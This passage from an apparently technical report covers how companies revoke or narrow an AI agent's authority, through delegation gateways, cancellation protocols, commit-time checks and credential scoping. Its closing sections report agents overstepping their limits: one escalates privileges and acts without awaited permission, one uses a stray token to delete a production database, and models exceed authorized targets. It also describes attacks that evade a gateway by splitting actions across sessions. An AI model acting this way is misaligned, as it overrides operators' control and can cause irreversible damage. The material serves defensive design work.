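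The company may also suspect an agent without having revoked anything. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the most that an agent's delegated authority allows from what the agent can use at the moment. If a monitor rates the purchasing agent as high risk, the sub-agent's delegation is still valid, but the company might limit the sub-agent to reading until someone has investigated. VERA's rule doesn't cover this case, because no delegation has disappeared from the graph.

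### Bounded Agents: limiting a chain before anyone revokes it

Since a revocation may arrive late, it helps if each agent in a chain can do less than the one before it. Muruaga proposes a gateway, outside the language model, that calculates the narrower right at every hop. An agent's scope S has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and a set X of prohibited combinations of actions. When an agent delegates, the gateway combines its scope with the scope for the sub-agent's role:

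```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

The sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data permitted by both its parent agent's scope and its role's scope, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. If the purchasing agent may read and write, and the invoice reader role allows the sub-agent to read and to send email, the sub-agent may only read.

The gateway also keeps a budget for the chain, with limits on depth, irreversible effects and computing cost, among others. What a parent has already used counts towards its sub-agent's limits. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, a sub-agent can never affect more resources than its parent can.

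The prohibited combinations address a weakness of ordinary permissions. An agent that may read confidential contracts and send external email can leak a contract without exceeding either permission. If that pair is listed as a prohibited combination, the gateway refuses to send the email once the agent has read a contract in the same session.

Muruaga tested the rules for delegation in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops, and all gave the expected result. To test the gateway against an agent under an attacker's control, he inserted a malicious tool call directly into the agent's run after its first legitimate call, so the test did not depend on whether the model resisted the attack. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

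| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing data | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The protection depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. In another benchmark, the gateway stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but about 40% succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair from the list. The gateway was much weaker against single harmful actions, and 60% of them succeeded because the agent had permission to perform them. A payment to the wrong supplier could be one such action.

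The gateway decided in less than a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases, not counting network delays. The larger drawback was a drop in the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 13.9 percentage points under the strict settings and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions.

These results measure how much damage a chain can do while its authority is valid, not how quickly a company can revoke that authority. A gateway that handles every call in the chain would also be a good place to enforce a revocation, because it could refuse the purchasing agent and all its sub-agents at once.

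The gateway keeps a separate history for each session. In Muruaga's tests, an attack that split the prohibited actions between two sessions got through. An operator who stops a suspicious agent and restarts it in a new session should therefore carry over the old session's history and spent budget, because the new session would otherwise start with an empty history and an unspent budget.

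## Work already under way when access is cut

Withdrawing an agent's authority affects only requests that a service has not yet accepted. An in-flight operation is work that the service accepted before the revocation and that can still take effect afterwards. It belongs to the settling stage, which neither latency nor exposure measures.

### Why a refused token doesn't stop a queued job

Suppose the finance director revokes the purchasing agent's permission to spend at 9:00, and the payment server starts refusing its payments 40 seconds later. By then, the agent has already handed work to several services.

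| Work | What happens after the refusal | Why the token makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job: payments waiting at the payment server | a background program sends them to the bank | the program uses the server's own credentials |
| Scheduled task: a weekly order of printer paper | the scheduler orders more paper on Friday | the scheduler stored the instruction and runs it under its own account |
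| Reservation: 500 chairs that a supplier is holding until noon | a message the agent has already queued confirms the purchase at 11:00 | the supplier honors the reservation number and doesn't look at the token |
| Accepted order | the supplier ships it at 4 p.m. | the supplier checked the token when it took the order |

When operations arrive at a steady rate, the number in flight is the rate at which the service accepts them multiplied by the time each one waits. If the agent makes one payment every ten seconds and each waits 15 minutes in the queue, 90 payments are waiting at any moment. The agent submits another four in the 40 seconds between the director's decision and the payment server rejecting its requests. Instant revocation would prevent only those four of the 94 payments that go out after the decision.

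### Cancelling, ending, revoking and preventing

An operator who wants to stop the agent has four options, which are easy to confuse. The table draws on Zhu and Wang's comparison in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*.

| Act | What the operator knows afterwards | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a task | the service has received a request to stop | the service finishes the task anyway |
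| Ending a process | the agent's program no longer runs on that machine | queues, schedulers and sub-agents elsewhere carry on |
| Revoking a token | servers that have the news refuse that token | earlier work goes ahead, as does work under tokens derived from it |
| Preventing an effect | the service that would make a change refuses to make it | changes from before the refusal remain |

Even if an operator successfully cancels the purchasing agent's task, ends its process and revokes its token, the queued message can still turn the reservation into an order for 500 chairs. To prevent the order, somebody has to remove the message from the queue or contact the supplier.

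The order of revocation and cancellation also matters. If the operator revokes the token first, the agent's software may be unable to cancel the task, because a cancellation request also needs a valid token. If the operator cancels first, the agent can start another task before its token is revoked. The operator can avoid both problems by revoking the token first and then cancelling with a separate administrator's credential.

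### What MCP and A2A promise about cancellation

Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent's client software that connects over HTTP cancels an ordinary request by closing the stream on which it was waiting for the response. The server should then stop processing, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or can't cancel the request. It should send no response either way, so the client gets no confirmation of whether the tool acted. A client that times out should also cancel the request, which leaves the same uncertainty.

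A server that accepts a cancellation may not be able to interrupt the tool. The Model Context Protocol's Ruby SDK sends running tool code a signal that it can check periodically, but does not interrupt it. A payment tool that never checks the signal would run to the end.

For longer work, an MCP server can reply at once with a task identifier, which the client uses to ask for the result later. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) requires the server to acknowledge a client's request to cancel such a task, but doesn't require it to stop the work. The task may keep the status "working" afterward, and it may end as "completed". An earlier version returned the task's status in reply to a cancellation request. Chang and McCaffrey removed the status from the reply because a separate program often decides later whether to stop, so the status would seldom have been informative.

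An operator who needs to know the outcome should keep checking the task's status until it is final, which requires the task identifier. The extension has no method for listing tasks, because many servers can't tell which tasks belong to which client. If the operator ends the agent's process before saving the task identifiers, the tasks continue and the operator has no standard way to find them. The status "cancelled" means only that the task didn't finish, so a batch of 200 payments could have that status after 120 had gone out.

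Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes an operation for cancelling a task, but an agent can reply with an error if it is too late to cancel. Zhu and Wang describe the operation as an attempt that doesn't guarantee all the underlying work has stopped. According to *Method*, a reference page for Google Cloud's version of A2A, the client should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. A supplier's agent could stop sending updates and still ship the order.

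These rules are reasonable, because no protocol can make a remote service undo what it has already done. But they mean an operator shouldn't record an acknowledgment as proof that the agent has stopped.

### How well agent frameworks stop

An agent framework, the software that carries out the model's chosen actions, has its own stop controls. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested approval gates, cancellation and timeouts in six widely used open-source frameworks. In all six, an action covered by one of these controls could still take effect during a pause or after a cancellation or timeout.

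Five of the frameworks can ask a person for approval before an action. In all five, the request paused only its own branch of the work, and a parallel action went ahead. If the purchasing agent asks the director to approve a payment and confirms the order with the supplier in the same step, the confirmation can go out while the director is still deciding. Khan also found actions that ran twice after a pause, and others that took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

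Khan tested the controls without a language model, so the faults lie in the frameworks. How often they matter depends on the model's plans. With real models choosing the actions, actions escaped the approval gate in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. In more natural test tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, and the fault appeared only when an attacker's instructions triggered it. A gate outside the framework blocked every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each write, but it works only if every action passes through it.

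### Checking authority again at the moment of commitment

A payment server usually checks the agent's authority when it accepts a payment into the queue. It could check again at the commit point, the last moment when it can still stop the payment. The 90 queued payments would then fail too, provided the server had received notice of the revocation by that point.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, sets out what such a check should cover. For a payment of $4,800 to a supplier, the server would need to establish five things:

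- **A live grant.** The director's approval still stands.
- **Current premises.** The facts behind the approval, such as the supplier's bank details, haven't changed.
- **Completed dependencies.** Any earlier step, such as confirming delivery of the goods, has finished.
- **An exact match.** The amount and recipient are the ones the director approved.
- **A permitted path.** Nobody has cancelled this run of the agent.

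All five have to belong to the same approval. Suppose the director approves the payment, and the supplier then changes its bank account. The director approves the payment to the new account but then withdraws that approval. The original approval is still live, but only for the old account. If the server checks separately for any live approval and for any approval with the current bank details, it will find both and make a payment that nobody currently approves.

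The check and the payment must also form one indivisible step. In three test services, Santos-Grueiro withdrew authority just after a successful final check. All three services still made the change when the check and the write were separate operations, but a service that did both under one lock refused it.

Telling the agent about a revocation is less dependable. Santos-Grueiro gave five models a set of tasks with the rule that they could make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During each task, the approval or one of the conditions changed.

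| Model | Unauthorized changes with no notice | Unauthorized changes with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. A notice is worth sending because it nearly eliminated unauthorized changes by the three strongest models. But it has to arrive in time. Qwen had sent the requests for 12 of its 15 unauthorized changes before the notice could reach it. In a related test with the LangChain framework, the approval changed after the model had made its request, and the model had no further turn to react. LangChain applied all 28 such writes, while the service applied none when there was a check at the commit point.

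The check is harder when one service holds the approvals and another makes the payment, because the payment server can't lock the approval service's records. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The approval service issues the permit, and the payment server uses it up in the same step as the payment. If the permit lasts a time τ and each server's clock is off by at most ε, the payment can happen no later than

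```
τ + 2ε
```

after the approval service issued the permit. A revocation during that time has no effect on it. With a ten-second permit, a withdrawn approval could therefore still lead to a payment for about ten seconds, but only to the one payment the permit names.

Getting and using a permit took about 50 milliseconds in the tests. When 16 attempts to change the same record ran at once, the first write changed the record's version, so the other 15 permits no longer matched it and were refused. This is safe, but it would cause many refusals on a busy ledger. A payment server can make this check only for payments that pass through it, and it can't check a condition that the company left out of its policy.

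### Zhu and Wang's protocol for retiring an authority

A commit-time check determines whether one payment may go ahead. After an incident, the company also wants to know whether any work based on the withdrawn authority remains anywhere. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol to check this. They call the original source of an agent's authority, such as the finance director's grant to the purchasing agent, a root. Each version of a root has a number, called its epoch.

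1. **Retire the root.** A central ledger permanently marks the current epoch as retired. In the same step, it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already on their way between them.
2. **Stop new grants.** From that moment, the issuer refuses to create, pass on or widen any right under the old epoch.
3. **Find the dependent work.** Each task, token, queue entry, schedule and reservation has a record of the authority it is using. Those that use the retired root go on the list of work to settle.
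4. **Place the barriers.** Every service that can cause an effect installs a barrier against the old epoch. It refuses any attempt that comes after the barrier and writes a receipt for each one it accepted before.
5. **Account for the messages.** Every message between services has its own identifier. Each must end in exactly one way: a known service accepted it, a barrier stopped it, or it expired.
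6. **Combine the evidence.** Each service signs a report. A verifier checks that the reports are complete and consistent, and returns a verdict.

Retiring the root doesn't stop effects by itself, because the retirement reaches services at different times. If the ledger retires the root at 9:00:00 and the payment server installs its barrier at 9:00:04, a payment at 9:00:02 can still go through. The protocol allows this but requires a receipt. Each service checks a payment only against its own barrier, so the services' clocks don't have to be synchronized.

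The verifier has to account for messages separately because two services can both be idle while work is still moving between them. The purchasing system might check its outgoing queue just before it sends an order, and the supplier might check its incoming queue just before the order arrives. Both would correctly report an empty queue. The verifier matches message identifiers instead of comparing totals, because a lost message and a duplicate would cancel out in the totals.

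| Verdict | When the verifier returns it |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | the retired root can cause no new effect at any service on the list |
| Not quiescent | the evidence shows work that is still open, such as an unsettled message |
| Indeterminate | evidence is missing or contradictory |

Waiting never turns either of the other verdicts into "quiescent". If a supplier doesn't respond for a week, the verdict is still "indeterminate".

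### A worker with two sources of authority

Zhu and Wang's main example is a remote worker that acts under two roots, A and B. At the company, this worker could be an ordering program that serves both the purchasing agent and a maintenance agent. The purchasing agent has queued an order and reserved the goods under A. The company then retires A.

Under VERA's rule for delegation chains, the worker keeps its authority from B and can continue with the maintenance agent's orders. But the rule doesn't cover orders already in the queue, so the worker may complete the purchasing agent's order because it still has authority from B.

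Zhu and Wang therefore record which root each piece of work uses. When root A is lost, an order running under A can continue only if the system newly decides that root B alone authorizes exactly that order, and then switches the order to B in one step. The switch can't widen what the order does. If the order needed approval from both A and B, it ends when A is lost.

### What the 17 test cases establish

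Zhu and Wang tested their implementation on 17 cases, and all 17 ended as they had specified beforehand. The most informative cases differ only in how the operator tried to stop work that was already scheduled.

| What the operator did | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received an acknowledgment | 2 of 2 |
| Also retired the root, but placed no barrier | 1 of 1 |
| Also retired the root and placed a barrier | 0 of 2 |

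The barrier also held after a restart and against a program that had read the ledger before the company retired the root. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the records of some runs and recalculated their digital fingerprints so the changes would not be obvious. The checker rejected all 44 altered records.

These results come from the authors' own test suite, which involved no live providers. The worker was a real process on one machine, but the effects were entries in a local file, and names such as MCP and A2A were only labels for types of service. The results support the claim that the program follows its design, but they don't establish that a payment firm or supplier could install the barriers, or how long a verdict would take.

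Getting outside services to cooperate is probably the main obstacle. If a supplier's portal offers no barrier, no expiry and no reliable way to check for pending orders, the verdict has to be "indeterminate". A better verifier wouldn't help, because a portal with a hidden pending order can look the same from outside as one without. An agent that buys from ordinary suppliers may therefore rarely get a "quiescent" verdict for all its work. The company could still apply the protocol to its own queue, ledger and payment server, and phone the suppliers that remain on the list.

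### Evidence that a revocation is complete

Liu and colleagues address the narrower question of when a company may report that its tool gateways have finished applying a revocation. They distinguish six stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | the issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | the transmitter has queued a message about it |
| C2 | the receiver has acknowledged the message |
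| C3 | the receiver has checked and stored the message |
| C4 | every gateway has started to refuse the agent and has sent a receipt |
| C5 | no forbidden effect has occurred at any gateway during a set period |

A revocation of the delegated right e is complete for the period W if

```
C0(e) and, for every gateway g, C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)
```

C1 to C3 show that the message is making progress, but not what the result is. In the Keycloak test, the evidence up to C3 was the same whether or not the gateways refused the agent, so no rule based on that evidence alone can be right in both cases.

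The evidence for C5 must come from outside the gateway, because a faulty gateway could report a refusal and still pass the call on. Liu and colleagues inspected the files and the database directly.

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that applies the full rule and tested it on 14 faults, such as missing or conflicting receipts, all of which it handled as intended. In a comparison of eight cases, declaring completion at C3 was wrong in seven, waiting for C4 was wrong in five, and applying the full rule was wrong in none. They chose cases that would expose the weaker rules, so these aren't error rates for ordinary revocations. The monitor also keeps a violation on record even if the missing receipt arrives later, which matters because the payment has already gone out.

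In an earlier test, 112 of 225 calls got through although both receivers had acknowledged the revocation. The result doesn't seem to depend on one product, because the researchers got the same number with different policy software and a different way of blocking the updates. When they removed the block and the gateways caught up, no further calls got through.

The verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period that the company specified in advance. If the period is ten minutes, the monitor could report completion on Monday even though the purchasing agent's scheduled order would still go out on Friday. The company needs an inventory of operations already under way to choose a long enough period. Zhu and Wang's certificate has no time limit, because the barriers stay in place, but it depends on more assumptions about the services.

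### What revocation can't undo

When access ends, some effects are already final. The purchasing agent may have read confidential contracts, and their contents may now be in its conversation history, in logs or with a sub-agent. Revocation prevents further reading, and the company can delete the copies it knows about, but it can't take back a price that the agent has already disclosed to a supplier. Neither Santos-Grueiro's design nor Zhu and Wang's is meant to protect information that has already got out.

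Messages and completed payments are also outside the company's control. For these, it has to rely on compensation, a new action meant to offset the earlier one.

| Effect | Possible compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong ledger entry | a correcting entry | reports and decisions based on the wrong figure |
| An order | a cancellation or return | a fee, or goods that the supplier won't take back |
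| An email to a supplier | a correction | the supplier has read the original and may have acted on it |
| A completed payment | a request for a refund | the recipient may refuse or disappear |

Compensation doesn't happen automatically when access is revoked. Zhu and Wang compare it with sagas, a way of organizing long database transactions in which the developer writes a separate compensating action for completed steps. For an agent, this action also needs its own authority, because the purchasing agent has just lost the right to spend, and an agent that paid the wrong supplier is a poor choice to arrange the refund. The company could leave this to a clerk or to a separate program that can cancel orders and request refunds but can't buy anything.

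The clerk must first find out what happened. If a payment timed out and nobody knows whether it went through, requesting a refund might return money the company never sent, and paying again might pay the supplier twice. The receipts in Zhu and Wang's protocol help because they list every effect that a service accepted after the root was retired and before the service reached its own barrier. For anything the agent did earlier, the clerk has to use the ordinary logs.

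Compensating for everything would often do more harm than good. Most of the 94 payments made after the director's 9:00 decision may be for genuine invoices, and the decision alone doesn't make them wrong. Reversing them all would leave honest suppliers unpaid and add 94 transactions that could also fail.

A company can reduce the need for compensation by delaying effects that are hard to reverse. If the mail server holds the agent's messages to suppliers for ten minutes, an operator can delete a bad one before anybody reads it. The delay leaves more operations in flight at any moment, so it helps only if the operator can find and stop them and somebody notices the problem within ten minutes.

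## Removing write or spending rights from a running agent

If the purchasing agent pays the wrong supplier, the company may want to stop its payments but let it keep reading invoices, because evidence that justifies stopping payments often doesn't justify stopping everything. The company can completely withdraw the agent's right to pay or write, or it can require a person to approve each payment the agent proposes.

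### Why nobody can edit a signed token

The authorization server calculates a token's signature from the token's whole content. If the agent's ledger token lists the scopes "read" and "write" and somebody deletes "write", the signature no longer matches and the ledger server refuses the token, even for reading. The authorization server can sign a second token that lists only "read", but the agent still holds the first one.

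The company can therefore either get servers to refuse the old token or have some component apply a stricter rule than the token states. CAEP's token-claims-change event can announce such a rule, but the draft interoperability profile doesn't require products to support this event.

### Four ways to remove one right

| Design | What changes | Who enforces it | When it takes effect | What gets around it |
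|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate credential for each right | an administrator revokes only the payment credential | the payment server | when the server learns of the revocation, or when the credential expires | another credential that also permits payments |
| New tokens with fewer scopes | the authorization server leaves out "write" | the ledger server, which reads the scopes | when the old token expires | the old token, or a scope that overlaps with the missing one |
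| A rule at a gateway or resource server | the component refuses write calls, whatever the token permits | that component | at the first call after the rule arrives | for a gateway, a direct route to the ledger server |
| A limit at the payment provider | the provider lowers the agent's spending limit, if necessary to zero | the provider or the bank | at the next payment authorization after the change | other ways to pay, and payments already authorized |

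Read and payment credentials must be separate before an administrator needs to revoke one of them. If the purchasing agent uses one token for both reading invoices and paying them, an administrator can't revoke its right to pay without also revoking its right to read. Even with a separate payment token, if the token lasts five minutes and no revocation notices are sent, an agent that pays every ten seconds could make up to 30 more payments before the token expires.

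Issuing new tokens with fewer scopes works with any resource server that reads scopes, but it is usually the slowest design. In Entra ID, a changed role or group may not take effect for up to a day. Removing "write" also changes nothing if the agent's token still lists a general "ledger administration" scope that implies it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), the Model Context Protocol requires servers to take into account that a broad scope can imply narrower ones.

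*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) maps how the scopes of ten widely used services overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy, so removing one branch may leave an operation available through another. Scope names can also be misleading. The scope for reading the user's own events sounds narrower than the one for reading events in general, but it permits more operations.

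A rule at a gateway can take effect within seconds and doesn't depend on the token's scopes. The rule has to check each call. Removing the payment tool from the list the model sees is a weaker measure. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit control which tools a model can see but don't, by default, authorize each call with its actual amounts and recipients.

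The payment provider's limit still holds if the agent finds a way around the company's gateway, because the provider checks every new authorization on the card or account. But the limit applies only to that card or account, so it doesn't block orders from a supplier that ships on credit and bills at the end of the month. A company should therefore use both a gateway rule and a provider limit to control spending.

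### Requiring approval for each payment

Holding payments for approval keeps the agent useful, but few companies can approve every payment at an agent's speed. An agent that requests a payment every ten seconds produces 360 requests an hour, and a clerk who needs 30 seconds for each can handle only 120. Zhu and colleagues warn that constant confirmation leads to decision fatigue, and a tired clerk may start approving payments without reading them. The company could require approval only for payments above a certain amount or to a new bank account, and reject or postpone the rest.

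An approval also has to apply to one exact payment. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that ties a user's approval to a standardized description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself, so the agent never receives a payment credential.

### MiniScope: changing a permission entry instead of a token

MiniScope, a research system from the University of California, Berkeley, and IBM, applies the gateway design to agents that use services such as Gmail and Slack.

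1. The agent submits a plan that lists the tool calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, and asks the user to approve any that the agent doesn't have yet.
3. The agent receives a session token that works only at MiniScope, which keeps the user's real credentials.
4. For each call, MiniScope looks up the permissions recorded for that session. It forwards a permitted call with the real credential, and answers any other with "insufficient permission".

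To withdraw a right, the user edits the permission entry. The agent's session token stays the same, but it only refers to the entry, so the next call that needs the right should fail. A company that adopts this design has to make sure the edit reaches running sessions. MiniScope copies the user's permissions at the start of each session, so changing only the permanent entry might not affect an agent already working from its copy.

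The calculation in step 2 is an optimization problem:

```
minimize  Σ cost(v) · x(v)
```

MiniScope selects scopes so that at least one covers each planned call, while minimizing the total number of operations permitted, summed over the selected scopes. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. An administrator could use the same map between scopes and operations to find every scope that still permits a withdrawn action.

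MiniScope added between 1% and 7% to the agent's running time on synthetic requests. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation in 18–60% of cases, depending on the type of user. It can't distinguish between actions within one scope, so it would treat a payment to the wrong supplier like one to the right supplier. It covers only single agents.

### SAGA: withdrawing contact with another agent

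If the purchasing agent pays through a separate payment agent, the company can remove the purchasing agent's spending right by ending contact between the two. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to control such contact. Each user registers their agents with a central service, the Provider, and sets a contact policy that determines which other agents may contact them.

Before the purchasing agent can contact the payment agent, it has to get a one-time key from the Provider, which checks the policy. The payment agent then uses this key to issue a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. From then on, the two agents communicate directly until the token runs out. The policy also sets how many one-time keys the purchasing agent may have, which limits the total:

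```
most requests = number of keys × requests per token
```

With 15 keys and ten requests per token, the purchasing agent can make 150 requests before the payment agent's user has to renew its budget.

To block the purchasing agent, the payment agent's user sets that budget to −1, and the Provider issues no more keys. Syros and colleagues are less clear about whether this ends a token that the purchasing agent already has. They write in one passage that a token stops working when the user removes its holder from the contact list. In another, they write that blocking only prevents the agent from getting new keys. The receiving agent checks a token's holder, expiry and request count, but not the contact policy. An operator should therefore assume that the blocked agent can still use the token's remaining requests. With ten requests per token and two calls a second, these would last at most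 five seconds.

In tests with the two agents in Asia and Europe and the Provider on the US West Coast, the protocol added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took at least 28 seconds. Most of the added time came from contacting the Provider, which the purchasing agent has to do again for each new token.

### Lingering Authority: rights that end with a subtask

MiniScope and SAGA both rely on somebody to notice that a right should be removed. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes ending temporary rights automatically when the work that justified them is finished. He tested this with PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools. For each task, a written contract lists the agent's initial rights, the further rights it may request, the events that end them, and the actions it may never take.

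In his main example, an agent has to add a time limit to one part of a program and carry the change over into a second file.

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
2. It requests access to the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO gives it a handle, a reference that is valid only for that file, that kind of access and that grant.
3. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
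4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it closes the grant and removes the handle from the agent's options.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

Only trusted events, such as a test that PORTICO itself has run or a person's approval, can open or close a grant, so the agent can't extend a right by writing that it hasn't finished. A company could apply the same idea to the ledger by giving the purchasing agent write access for one batch of invoices and ending that access when the ledger server confirms that the batch balances.

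Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them.

| Test | PORTICO | Same rights, never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed in the reuse test | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Old right still usable after the subtask | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden writes through an old handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tasks completed in real software projects, over several model setups | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

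The second and third rows mainly confirm that PORTICO works as designed, since a system without revocation will accept an old handle. The last row shows that revocation can also cause failures. The 11 failures occurred where a contract ended a right too early or provided no trusted way to restore it, or where the agent didn't request a new grant.

Temporary rights still worked much better than a fixed minimum. In 37 tasks that needed access beyond the initial rights, agents limited to the initial rights succeeded in 21% of runs, compared with 87% for agents with temporary grants and 97% for agents with a fixed list of broadly permitted tools. But agents with the fixed list stayed within the contract in only 92% of runs, while those with temporary grants always did. This perfect score depends on the contract, which defined both what PORTICO enforced and what counted as a violation.

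PORTICO handled one request at a time in these tests. If several run at once, the monitor must recheck the handle immediately before each effect. Otherwise, closing a grant stops new requests but not those the monitor has already permitted.

### Payments that the bank has authorized but nobody has captured

Withdrawing a payment credential can also come too late to stop some payments, because a card payment usually has two steps. First, the bank that issued the card approves and reserves the amount (authorization). Then the supplier claims the money (capture), often only when it ships the goods.

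If the company cancels the agent's card between authorization and capture, the bank refuses new authorizations, but the supplier can generally still capture the old one. To prevent this, the company has to ask the supplier to cancel the order and release the reserved money. An uncaptured authorization lapses, typically after some days. After capture, the company needs a refund.

Payment protocols for agents limit spending mainly in advance. In the first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, the user signs a mandate that describes what the agent may buy. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published the same month, uses payment tokens restricted to one merchant, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. Like a signed access token, a signed mandate doesn't show whether it has since been withdrawn. Before relying on either protocol, a company should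 ask its payment provider who can cancel an unused mandate or token, how quickly the merchant's side will refuse it, and what happens to payments already authorized.

### One demotion from the decision to the last effect

Suppose the finance director decides at 9:00:00 to withdraw the purchasing agent's rights to pay and to write to the ledger, while leaving it able to read invoices. Of the agent's two calls a second, one in 20 is a payment and one in four is a ledger entry. The delays come from earlier examples:

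- The payment server starts to refuse the agent after 40 seconds. It holds each accepted payment in a queue for 15 minutes, and 90 are waiting at 9:00:00.
- The agent's ledger entries go through a gateway that relies on cached permissions and may take 70 seconds to refuse them.
- The sub-agent writes directly to the ledger server, once every two seconds, with a self-contained token that it received just before 9:00:00 and that lasts five minutes. The authorization server refuses to renew it.
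- At 8:50 the agent ordered chairs by card. The supplier will capture the payment when it ships them at 4 p.m.

An administrator has also cancelled the weekly paper order.

| Time | What happens | What has gone through since 9:00:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:40 | the payment server refuses the agent's next payment | 4 new payments have joined the queue |
| 9:01:10 | the gateway refuses the agent's next ledger entry | 35 entries from the agent |
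| 9:05:00 | the sub-agent's token expires | 150 entries from the sub-agent |
| 9:15:40 | the last queued payment goes to the bank | 94 payments |
| 16:00:00 | the supplier ships the chairs and captures the money | 1 card payment |

The slowest step is the capture, which happens seven hours after the decision. No change to the agent's tokens affects it, so someone has to contact the supplier before the chairs ship.

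The payment queue is the slowest step that the company controls. If the payment server checked the agent's authority again before sending each payment, it would send only the four that leave the queue before it receives notice at 9:00:40 that the authority was withdrawn. The money for the other 90 would stay in the company's account.

Refusal takes longest on the sub-agent's direct route, which accounts for 150 of the 185 late ledger entries. If the sub-agent's calls also went through the gateway, it would lose write access after 70 seconds and make 35 late entries instead of 150.

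### What an agent does after a refusal

An agent that has lost only one right keeps running, and its model determines how it responds when a payment fails. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access control system for agents, lists four possible settings for this response. The agent can ask the user for the missing permission, skip the action and suggest an alternative, work out which permissions it needs and wait for confirmation, or retry until the system has set them automatically. The fourth setting would undo a deliberate revocation. Operators choose these settings in the agent's instructions, which a faulty agent may not follow, so the gateway still has to block the payment.

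A clear refusal can prevent pointless retries. In the coding toolkit used by *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), an extension can block a tool call before it runs and send the model a reason. For the purchasing agent, the message could state that an administrator has withdrawn its right to pay, that retrying won't help, that it may still read invoices, and which clerk now handles payments. Otherwise, the model might treat the withdrawal as an outage. The message shouldn't explain how the company detected the problem, because an attacker who controls the agent would read that too.

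The company might also hide the payment tool from the agent to reduce the number of attempts. Santos-Grueiro's results are mixed. In one set of 20 runs, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden requests when the agent saw only its current options and 84 when it saw a broader list. In a smaller set, it blocked 48 with the shorter list and 39 with the broader one.

Refusals can leave work half finished. The agent may have marked an invoice as "being paid" just before it lost the rights to pay it and to correct the ledger. The company could leave the agent one write permission, limited to adding items to a handover list for the clerk. This list should include payments that the agent started but has no result for. If the agent is faulty, its list may be wrong, so the clerk has to compare it with the payment server's log.

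### Covering every credential within reach

Some agents have responded to missing access by looking for another way to get it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026), a case study of one agent, reports that the agent tried a higher level of privilege after each failed operation. The agent also asked for permission but went ahead without waiting for an answer.

SecurityV0 (2026) describes a more damaging case at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, a coding agent working in the company's test environment had a credential fail. It found an unrelated access token in the code and used it to delete the production database. SecurityWeek reports that an Anthropic model, in a cybersecurity exercise that had become impossible to complete, took a password from an outside organization's system and used it to gain administrator access. Anthropic considers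 the behavior in its exercises unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But the PocketOS agent was doing ordinary programming work, so an agent may use a credential it finds even without such an instruction.

Newer models may do this less often. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fast Company Middle East, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A company's own test can't establish how a model will behave in another organization's purchasing system. Agents also tend to use more privilege than they need when nothing has gone wrong. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than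 30% of the time.

A demotion therefore has to cover every credential that the agent could use to pay or write, including those that nobody gave it for that purpose. For the purchasing agent, these might include the API key for a supplier's portal, a card number saved in a browser, its sub-agents' tokens and the settings files on its machine. Read access matters too, because an agent that can still open the company's files may find a password in one of them. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however capable it is. MiniScope applies this principle by keeping the real credentials at the gateway, but it can't protect a password left in a document.

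### Restoring the right with new tokens

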